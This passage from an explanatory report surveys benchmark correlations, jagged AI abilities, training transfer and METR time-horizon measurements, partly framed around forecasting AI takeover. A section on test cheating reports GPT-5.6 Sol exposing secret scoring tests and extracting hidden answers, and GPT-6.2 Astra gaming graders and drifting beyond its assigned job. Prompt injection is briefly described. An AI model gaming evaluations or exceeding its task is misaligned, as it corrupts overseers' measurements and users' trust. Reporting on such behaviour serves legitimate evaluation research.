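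Zhu also looked for a second dimension in the four of the 12 benchmarks that test paid professional work or tool use. The four didn't form their own factor, which they should have if they measured a distinct ability. But three factors together predicted a model's score on these benchmarks slightly better than a plain average of its other scores did, explaining 81% of the variance instead of 77%. The advantage disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. There is probably some structure beyond the general factor, but it is small on these tests.

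### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the general factor has passed its peak. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and grouped the models into four periods. For each period, he analysed the models that had scores on four tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming problems.

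| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that until early 2024 developers all used the same method, building larger models and training them on more text, so the models differed mainly in how far they had been scaled up. Developers then began to specialise. The first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, arrived in the last period and were especially good at problems where a long search for the answer helps.

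The fall to 64% is based on only four models, so one unusual model could have caused most of it. Krakauer usually checks his components by shuffling the scores and seeing how large a component chance would produce. He couldn't do this for the last period because it had too few models, and he calls the apparent second factor there a descriptive observation. In every analysis where he could run the check, the first component passed and the second didn't.

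Correlations can also fall because the models being compared have become more alike. Height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, though it matters a lot in the general population. Similarly, when the best models all get close to full marks on a test, the small differences between them are mostly noise. Krakauer estimates that scores on the general knowledge test level off at about 94%, and he warns that a benchmark loses its value for this kind of analysis once models approach its ceiling.

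The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is somewhat better supported, with eight models in one period and seven in the next. It also appears when he adds a fifth test, of doctoral-level science. But when he pools the models from all periods, the first component on the original four tests stays above 90% throughout. Zhu's 79.4% comes from a leaderboard almost two years after the first reasoning models. Because the tests are different, the two results can't show whether the general factor has weakened a little, but they make it unlikely that reasoning models broke it up.

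Krakauer also argues that models now gain some skills at the expense of others. After he subtracts the general factor from the scores on the five tests, seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores are negative, and the average is −0.24. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. If one is above zero, the others must average below zero. With five tests, that alone gives an average correlation of about −1/4.

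Competition mathematics scores still correlate with doctoral-level science scores (0.59), and school arithmetic scores still correlate with programming scores (0.53). This pattern is more informative than the average of the leftover correlations, because some models seem relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine procedures.

### What could make the scores rise together?

If a school gave the same spelling and long-division tests to all its pupils, aged six to sixteen, the two sets of scores would correlate strongly because older pupils are better at both. This correlation would not show that spelling and division are the same ability, or that practising one improves the other.

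Benchmark data has the same problem. Epoch warns that models released far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Some of its data runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the newer model would beat the older one on nearly every test, whatever the reason for the improvement.

Researchers can partly correct for this by estimating how much each score rises with release date and analysing only what remains. When Krakauer did this with 19 models and five tests, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the differences between models on the general factor. Removing the trend lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be zero. The correction may also remove too much, since newer models really are more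 capable.

Model size has a similar influence. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 19 reasoning and language tasks and found that one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. That factor partly tracked model size, measured as the number of adjustable values in each model. Controlling for size cut the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

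Kearns' results also depend on how he scaled the scores. When he rescaled them to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve, the dominant factor split into two of similar size, with 41% and 37% of the common variance. Zhu tried a related rescaling on the 2026 leaderboard and got the opposite result, with the first factor's share rising to 91.8%. The positive correlations are robust, but the number of factors behind them is less certain.

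Even among models of the same age and size, scores on different tests could be correlated because the tests overlap. Most benchmarks consist of written questions with a definite answer, so careful reading and following instructions help on all of these. Developers also train on much of the same internet text, and they know which benchmarks customers will look at.

Less familiar tests can help check for overlap. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine particular mental functions, and gave them to ten models. The models' combined results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, as a general factor would predict. But on one of the tests, which uses picture puzzles with a pattern to complete, the correlation was only 0.09. With ten models this figure is very imprecise, but it suggests that an ability can lie largely outside the general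 factor.

Epoch distinguishes between a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation for the general factor. In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

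Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people for more than a century. Spearman thought of the general factor as something like mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the factor would also appear if each test drew on a sample of many small abilities and the samples overlapped. In that case the general factor summarises a person's abilities without causing them.

The difference matters for AI takeover. If the deep explanation is right, a dangerous ability that models lack today will probably come with general progress, whether or not anyone wants it. If the contingent explanation is right, it will come when somebody trains for it or for something that overlaps with it enough. Neither explanation implies that the missing ability will arrive at the same time as the others.

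### Rising together without arriving together

Jaggedness is compatible with a general factor because the general factor describes how models compare with one another, not how they compare with people. The first step of the component analysis subtracts the average model's score on each benchmark, which removes all information about how high the scores are. If every model did 20 points worse at reading clocks, the correlation between clock reading and mathematics would stay the same, even though the models would be much further behind people at reading clocks.

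This also explains why Melanie Mitchell can be right that olympiad mathematics is a poor guide to a model's simpler skills, even though scores correlate more strongly among models than among people. We can predict a person's simpler skills because we know which tasks people find easy, but models may find different tasks easy. In the pattern-completion test, people solved about 81% of the puzzles when they saw pictures and about 44% when they saw strings of symbols, while models generally did better with symbols. Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of their tests were hardest for people and for models. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had a pattern similar to that of the roughly ten human participants. One scale can therefore work well for models but fail once people are added, which is why the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab needed four scales.

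Two abilities can rise together and still pass the human level at different times. Suppose, for example, that abilities A and B depend entirely on the same underlying score, which rises by 15 points a year. A reaches the human level when the score is 125, and B when it is 165.

| Year | Underlying score | A, relative to people | B, relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 0 | −40 |
| 1 | 140 | +15 | −25 |
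| 2 | 155 | +30 | −10 |
| 3 | 170 | +45 | +5 |

The two abilities correlate perfectly across the four models, and a component analysis would find one general factor that explains 100% of the variance. Yet B passes the human level about 2.7 years after A does, since (165 − 125) ÷ 15 ≈ 2.7. The gap between the two abilities stays at 40 points every year, so the model never becomes less jagged. For most of the third year, it is far better than people at A and still worse than them at B.

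The formula behind the Epoch index has the same property. If people score h on a benchmark, models match them when their capability reaches:

D + ln(h ÷ (1 − h)) ÷ α

The date when models match people on a benchmark depends on the benchmark's difficulty, its steepness and the human score, and all three can differ between benchmarks that correlate perfectly. For example, suppose people score 50% on two benchmarks, and the first benchmark's difficulty equals GPT-4's capability (1.60) while the second's equals GPT-5's (2.65). If capability rises by 0.55 a year, models would match people on the second benchmark about 1.9 years after the first.

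Real abilities don't follow a common score perfectly, because developers have different priorities. In the invented example, if each developer's models deviated from the common score on each ability, independently and with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would reach the human level at B before A in only about one case in 400, because the deviations would have to make up the 40-point gap between the human levels. If the two human levels were 125 and 130, the order would be reversed in more than a third of cases. A strong general factor therefore helps forecasters predict which of two abilities will reach the human level first, if the human levels are far enough apart, but it doesn't make both abilities reach it at the same time.

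Faster progress would also shorten the interval between A and B. If the underlying score rose by 30 points a year, B would follow A after 16 months instead of 32. To apply this reasoning to the abilities relevant to takeover, forecasters would need to know where the human level lies for each ability and whether that ability follows the general factor at all. The benchmarks in these studies mostly cover knowledge, mathematics, coding and office work, so they are of little help in forecasting an ability such as persuasion.

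## Why does one training process leave peaks and gaps?

Training gives a language model much more practice at some tasks than at others, which probably explains a good deal of its unevenness. Other failures have less to do with practice. A model may need information that nobody has written down, face someone trying to trick it, or have no record of what it did last week. The causes matter for forecasts because more training would close some of these gaps but not others.

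### Answers that a computer can check

In *Verifiability*, which Willison quoted in November 2025, Karpathy argues that models become very good at whatever they can practise automatically. For this, the model must be able to start afresh after each attempt and make a great many attempts, and a program must be able to score each one. Programming exercises meet all three conditions, because a computer can run the model's code against tests and then start again. For other tasks, developers have to hope that skill carries over from elsewhere, or use weaker methods such as imitation. Karpathy thinks this difference is what drives jagged progress.

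Toner puts the same cause first on her list of four. She contrasts mathematics and code with business strategy, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was right. She also gives the example of a parent planning the summer holidays, who has to fit together camps, dates, reviews and the children's friends. Most parents manage this, but it would be hard to write a program that scores the plan. How easily a computer can check an answer has little to do with how hard people find the task, so a model that improves fastest on checkable tasks will look strange by human standards.

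The explanation fits current models, which are strongest in mathematics and programming. But those subjects have other advantages, including a huge supply of worked examples. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, adds that checkable subjects attract more training environments, so it is hard to separate the effect of checking from the effect of developers' attention. Checkable answers make rapid progress possible, but someone still has to set up the training, and clock reading suggests that this attention matters a lot. A program could draw any number of clock faces and check every answer, yet a leading model in Stanford's index still struggled to read clocks.

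The range of answers that count as checkable is also growing. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) scores answers against a list of criteria and uses the score as the reward, which extends reinforcement learning to expert questions without a single right answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) casts doubt on whether checkable answers are necessary at all. The experiment kept the training method and the number of prompts the same, and varied only the kind of prompt and reward. Training on open-ended conversation, with a reward model in place of an answer key, greatly improved conversation and brought large gains in reasoning and coding. Training with checkable answers improved reasoning, but its gains in conversation levelled off far lower. Karpathy's account predicts the second result but not the first.

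### What developers choose to train

If developers' choices are a separate cause, some gaps should exist only because nobody has worked on them. Hearing may be one such gap. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) point out that months after the start-up Sesame AI released its voice models, they still far outperformed those of the largest AI companies. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the large companies had other priorities, and that known methods and better recordings, labelled for accents and interjections, would fill much of the gap. Khoja also co-wrote the ten-domain definition of AGI.

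A gap that remained after serious training would count against this explanation. So would finding that training on one subject improves everything else, because the choice of subject would then matter little. Several research groups have tested this second possibility by training a model on one kind of problem and evaluating it on others.

### Does practice in one subject improve others?

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 32 billion adjustable numbers, on six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means working out what a piece of code will do without running it. Each training run used 3,000 problems from a single subject. The models got better at mathematics, code and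 science even when the training problems came from another subject, but improved much less at logic, tables and simulation unless they practised them directly.

They think Qwen had already learned a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any practice in reasoning drew out that knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how much of each subject the pretraining text contained. The carry-over was also weaker for hard tests than for easy ones, even within mathematics and code.

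Training that improves one skill can weaken another. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained the smaller model mainly on hard mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its score on a competition test rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on simple programming exercises fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

They then trained both versions on about 92,000 problems from all six subjects. The larger version scored 45.2% on zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to work out from clues who lives in which house. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model of the same size whose developers had concentrated on mathematics, scored 0.5%. On the mathematics competition, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored higher, 47.5% to 34.9%. The puzzle comparison favors the broader training, which included puzzles of the same type, but it shows that training on mathematics alone gave the model very little skill at these puzzles.

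The effect also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and Google's Gemma on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

To find out why, the researchers compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 attempts at the same question before training, though some of these strategies may have been too rare to show up.

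They explain the results with a simplified model in which training keeps the strategies that worked on the practice problems and drops the rest. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem becomes:

P(favoured and works) ÷ P(favoured)

Suppose that before training a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that training eliminates C while keeping A and B in the same proportion. If only B solves a new problem, the model's chance of solving it rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3 ÷ 0.8). If only C solves it, the chance falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore make a model better at one task and worse at another, and which tasks those are depends on how often the model used each strategy before training.

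The measured results are also mixed. On BoxNet, a puzzle that Qwen rarely solved before training, mathematics training raised its success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In mathematics, training usually improved success on the first attempt but reduced the number of problems solved over 1,024 attempts.

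Other experiments also show skills carrying over from one subject to another, but the results differ on which subjects benefit. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, although the models stayed poor at the games. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds, using theoretical guarantees rather than measured accuracy, that training on mathematics helps every other subject tested, but training on those subjects helps mathematics little. In the six-subject experiment, mathematics gained readily. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves other skills better than training on worked solutions does, but improves them little.

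These results support something between Epoch's "deep" and "contingent" explanations for the general factor. Subjects share enough for practice in one to help another, but not enough for a developer to ignore a subject and expect it to keep up. The models in the two main experiments were far smaller than frontier models, whose developers train on many subjects at once. In the six-subject experiment, training on a mixture did about as well in each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better. So filling one gap doesn't necessarily open another, at least when the developer can add the new training without cutting the old.

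### Unwritten context, opponents and physical work

Toner's other three causes concern the setting in which a model works. She argues for them from examples, without test data.

A software project suits a language model because it consists of text that a user can paste into a prompt. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research funds at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward web portals and know which guidance documents are out of date. She also has to know whom to ask for an exception and stay on good terms with that person. Little of this is written down, and a system built to handle it for Georgetown might be no use at another university. Researchers could test whether missing context is the main cause of the gap by writing down everything such an employee knows and giving it to a model. If the model still failed, the main cause would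 be something else.

Hostile settings cause a different kind of gap. When a scientist uses a model for research, everyone involved wants it to succeed. An AI customer-service agent on the open web may meet people who want it to fail, and a military system certainly will. One common attack is prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. Toner says that models are getting somewhat harder to manipulate, but that a determined attacker can still succeed. Average scores are a poor guide to performance in these settings, because an opponent can look for the model's weakest point and attack it repeatedly. If models resisted determined attackers as well as they handle ordinary users, hostile settings would no longer cause a gap.

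Physical work is the last item on Toner's list. Some laboratories already automate experiments in which a machine mixes powders or liquids and measures the result, but her husband's chemistry research involves building a part, finding that it doesn't quite work, and making another. An experienced colleague could advise him over a video call, so the advice counts as "cognitive" work under the usual definition. Toner doubts that an AI system could give equally good advice without decades of handling equipment. She would be wrong if a model trained only on text and video could reliably guide this work.

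### No lasting memory

A model's network normally stays fixed after training, which probably makes the problem of unwritten context worse. A new employee at Georgetown also starts without knowing whom to ask, but learns within weeks.

Khoja and Hiscott think a real solution may require lasting changes to the network. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested in August 2025 that developers could train models specifically to learn from long inputs, and perhaps update the network during use. But the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that saved reasoning can provide some of the benefits of a changing network. If agents with fixed networks and good notes could improve at a job over months as people do, the lack of lasting memory would no longer explain much.

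### A theory of scattered knowledge

Economists and computer scientists have also proposed general theories of jaggedness. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) asks why a model can answer one question correctly but fail on another that looks almost identical. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answers follow a random walk along this line, so those for distant tasks are less closely related. The AI model has learned the answers at scattered points and makes the best possible guess in between.

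If a task lies in a gap of length L, at distance d from one end, the expected squared error is:

d × (L − d) ÷ L

The model's error is zero at the points it has learned and greatest in the middle of a long gap between them. Gans compares the model to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the distance, so somebody crossing the bridge is on a span that averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. When the learned points are scattered randomly, users meet gaps that are on average twice as long as the typical gap, and twice the error they would expect from it. A user who can't see the gaps may sensibly refuse to rely on a model that would be useful for many tasks.

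Gans's main result is that a larger model makes fewer errors but is just as jagged in relative terms. Doubling the number of supports on the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the long spans still make up 80% of the distance walked.

That result assumes that new knowledge arrives at random or evenly, but developers can instead target the weakest places. One extra support in the middle of each 8-metre span would leave spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres. The average span would then be 3.3 metres, and the span under the walker's feet would average 3.6 metres, so most of the relative unevenness would be gone. Gans recognises more regular coverage as a separate way to improve a model. His theory explains why unevenness could persist if models only grow in size, but it doesn't predict whether developers will fill the gaps. It also contains no comparison with people, so it describes unreliability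 among similar tasks better than it describes peaks and gaps against a human baseline.

### A theory of concentrated training

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) traces uneven abilities to the training process. Each training step changes the network's numbers in the direction that most reduces its error on the training objective, which may improve one ability a lot and another hardly at all. For example, if the objective strongly rewards predicting the next word but only weakly rewards long-term consistency, consistency will improve slowly. Because training is limited, effort that goes to one ability leaves less for the others, unless the abilities overlap enough for progress in one to help the rest.

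Shu and Wei present a theory without an experiment. Their central theorem, that concentrated training effort produces uneven gains, establishes less than it seems to. They define an ability's share of the effort as its share of the immediate changes that each training step makes to all the abilities, so abilities with a larger share improve more almost by definition. They also measure the unevenness of the gains, not of the finished model, so training that concentrated on a model's weakest ability would count as jagged even if it made the model's abilities more even.

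Shu and Wei's predictions are more useful, because experiments could refute them. They expect the concentration of effort early in training to predict later jaggedness better than model size does. They also expect a larger model with the same narrow objective to remain uneven, and a neglected ability to improve faster once developers add an objective for it. The gains from direct practice in the six-subject experiment fit the last prediction, but almost any theory of learning would have predicted them.

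### A small network with known parts

Researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires of a large model, or whether the model carries them out. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial task with two layers. The network receives a series of boards. On each board, four records put weights into five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot.

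The upper layer uses only the first slot. A high total there turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a medium total leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board has a 50% chance of a low total, 25% of a medium one and 25% of a high one. When it is on, the chances of low and high totals swap. To predict well, the network has to read the current board and keep track of the switch.

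Tsiokos trained networks of about 40,000 adjustable numbers only to predict the next board. He used a simple program, called a probe, to try to recover each slot's total from the network's internal values. The probe recovered the first slot's total on 97–98% of boards. For the other four slots, which are never needed to predict the next board, its success fell during training from about 30% to 5–10%. The networks had learned the lower layer unevenly, and the probe could still read the part that training rewarded.

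The networks' average prediction error was at most about one-thirtieth of the study's pass mark. Yet on some specially constructed sequences, the predicted chances were wrong by 25 percentage points, the error a network would make with the switch in the wrong position. In a later version of the experiment, three networks misread a total of 473 boards. Of these, 433 had first-slot totals close to the boundary between two categories, though only about 4% of all possible boards do.

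Matched experiments identified some of the causes:

- Some networks also learned to output the slot totals, though the part that made predictions had no direct access to this output. When Tsiokos connected the two, misread boards fell from 331, 725 and 637 in three runs to 117, 43 and 39.
- Networks that received the exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value, misread 0, 0 and 2 boards. With the same totals as plain numbers, they misread 317, 121 and 10.
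- Three networks that computed every total perfectly lost the ability after one further training step on prediction alone. On a sample of 128 boards, they then got 13, 2 and 11 completely right.

These causes explain only part of the failure. Tsiokos examined 162 selected sequences and found clearly wrong predictions on 42 of them. The network had misread the current board in 20 of those and had trouble carrying information forward in 3. He could not explain the other 19, or 45%. Some networks failed the study's tests even when given the exact totals as input. The sequences were not a random sample, so the percentages don't apply to the task as a whole, let alone to frontier models. But the experiment shows that a network can do very well on average and contain most of the information it needs, yet still fail in particular cases.

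### Will the gaps last?

Toner suggests that AI may keep getting better and may also stay bad at important things. She accepts that it could eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, but its abilities could remain uneven for a long time before then, just as hot and cold patches can persist in mixing fluids that end at one temperature. Some people expect AI to remove its own weaknesses once it can automate AI research, and Toner allows that they may be right.

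Khoja and Hiscott expect most gaps to close sooner. In their classification, some of the remaining problems need only ordinary engineering and others need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, but none needs a change as large as the one that produced modern language models.

| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | What they expect it to need |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning (SPACE) | GPT-4o 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8%, people 88.9% | Ordinary engineering |
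| Spatial memory (MindCube) | GPT-4o 38.8%, GPT-5 59.7%, people higher | Ordinary engineering |
| Judging whether a video is physically possible (IntPhys 2) | Best models slightly above chance | Probably ordinary engineering |
| Pattern puzzles shown as pictures | Top models 15–40 points worse than with text descriptions | Probably ordinary engineering |
| Invented facts (SimpleQA) | GPT-5 wrong on over 30% of questions; Claude models much less often | Ordinary engineering |
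| Lasting memory | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both at zero | A breakthrough |

Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on the ten-domain definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

Part of this forecast has already come true. In October 2025 models were still below human level on the ARC puzzles, and they have since passed the average person on ARC-AGI-2. Khoja and Hiscott had suspected that models had trouble seeing the puzzles, because they did much worse when an engineer enlarged the grids without changing the logic. Pattern-completion results from Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that this weakness persisted into 2026. Better software has eased the memory problem within a single long task, but the network still doesn't keep learning. For spatial reasoning, the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 took 15 months, and at that rate the remaining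 18 points would have taken about ten more months. This is an extrapolation, and we can't tell from the 2025 scores whether the gaps in spatial reasoning, physical intuition and avoiding invented facts have closed.

The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different abilities. The ten domains leave out physical skill, and they don't test whether a model can withstand an opponent or win the trust of a finance office. A model could score above 95% and still fail at much of what Toner describes. The gaps that have closed so far are also a biased sample. Once researchers turn a weakness into a benchmark, developers can measure their progress and train for it. Other weaknesses attract less work and never appear in the scores. The quick progress on ARC puzzles is therefore good evidence about other measurable gaps, but much weaker evidence about unwritten context,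 hostile opponents and physical work.

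## How well do models handle long tasks, and how reliably?

To take control from people, an AI system would probably have to work towards a goal for weeks or months, recover from its own mistakes and deal with people trying to stop it. The best models can reportedly finish some well-defined software tasks that take a skilled person a working week. Commentators often say that models are still worse than people at long-term planning and reliability, but this is no longer clearly true for such tasks. In everyday work at AI companies, agents still often fail at jobs of a few hours, and researchers have hardly begun to measure how well models plan against an opponent.

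### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the human working time of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

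P(success) = S(β × log₂(h ÷ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, as in the Epoch index. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These estimates put β at about 0.4, which is gentle enough that the model should still succeed about 40% of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon.

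The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time human professionals need for the task. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an employee who knew the project would finish sooner. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do two hours of that employee's normal work. A long task in METR's sense is more like fixing a complicated program, where each repair uncovers a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

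METR's time horizons use only the times of people who succeeded, so they don't show whether a model is more or less reliable than a person attempting the same task.

### From thirty seconds to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024. Most of the figures in the table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

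| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Reportedly about a working week |

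The later values are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). If a model solves nearly all the tasks, it fails too few to show where its success rate drops to 50%. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May and posted a notice the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

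In November, METR extended the range of task lengths it tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks far longer than the old ones and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a third-hand figure of a working week for the length of task AI can finish, taken from The Information along with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

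The figure is plausible. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon rose from 12 to 40 hours in the seven months between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, doubling about every four months. METR's earlier chart showed the same pace, although the two values come from different sets of tasks.

The rise has been faster than at least one professional forecaster expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave it about a one-in-five chance of passing 40 hours. In March she wrote that her software forecasts already looked much too conservative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) also warns that METR more often has to guess how long very long tasks take humans instead of measuring it.

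All of these horizons are for software and closely related work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons for these activities also grew exponentially, but their lengths were quite different. METR expects one model's horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model that can handle a week of programming may manage only minutes of some other kind of work.

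### Cheating on the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use for scoring. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

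METR could not get a robust estimate of the horizon because the result depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if those runs are excluded. If the model's success rate fell as gradually with task length as Claude Opus 4.5's does, counting cheating as success rather than failure would make the estimated horizon more than four times as long.

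None of the three methods is clearly right for measuring ability. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case counting its run as a failure would underestimate its ability. METR also thinks the prompt's wording can affect how much a model cheats. The cheating may have continued after Sol. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will reward, and says it often drifts beyond the job the user gave it.

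### How errors compound

Long tasks are hard partly because there are so many chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. This chance falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after about 693 steps at 99.9%. That improvement in accuracy would hardly show on an ordinary benchmark, but it lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

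Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this kind of execution separately from planning and knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, told them at every turn which words to look up, and asked for the running total. Even without having to plan, larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, including those that were almost perfect on a single turn.

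The experiment also showed that the simple formula is flawed, because an agent's accuracy can fall after its first error. When the researchers filled the conversation with wrong totals, models became more likely to make new mistakes. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before each answer did. GPT-5, the strongest reasoning model in the study, completed more than 1,000 steps in a single response.

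Error correction lets an agent complete longer tasks. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and corrects nine out of ten of them, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected mistake. The agent then has an even chance of completing 693 steps without one, compared with 69 steps if it corrected none. People make many mistakes over a week of work and still finish because they catch most of them.

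### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord turned compounding errors into a model of METR's data. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in each half-life:

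P(success) = 2^(−t ÷ h)

The half-life h is the 50% horizon. Setting the success rate to 80% gives t = 0.32 × h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Ord found that this rule fitted METR's early results reasonably well, and he took this as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can mean failing the whole task. He warned that the rule might not hold for other sets of tasks.

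The prediction is too high for three models tested on METR's original tasks. The measured values for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than tripled while the 80% horizon grew by only a third. Claude Mythos Preview later reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, at most a quarter as long.

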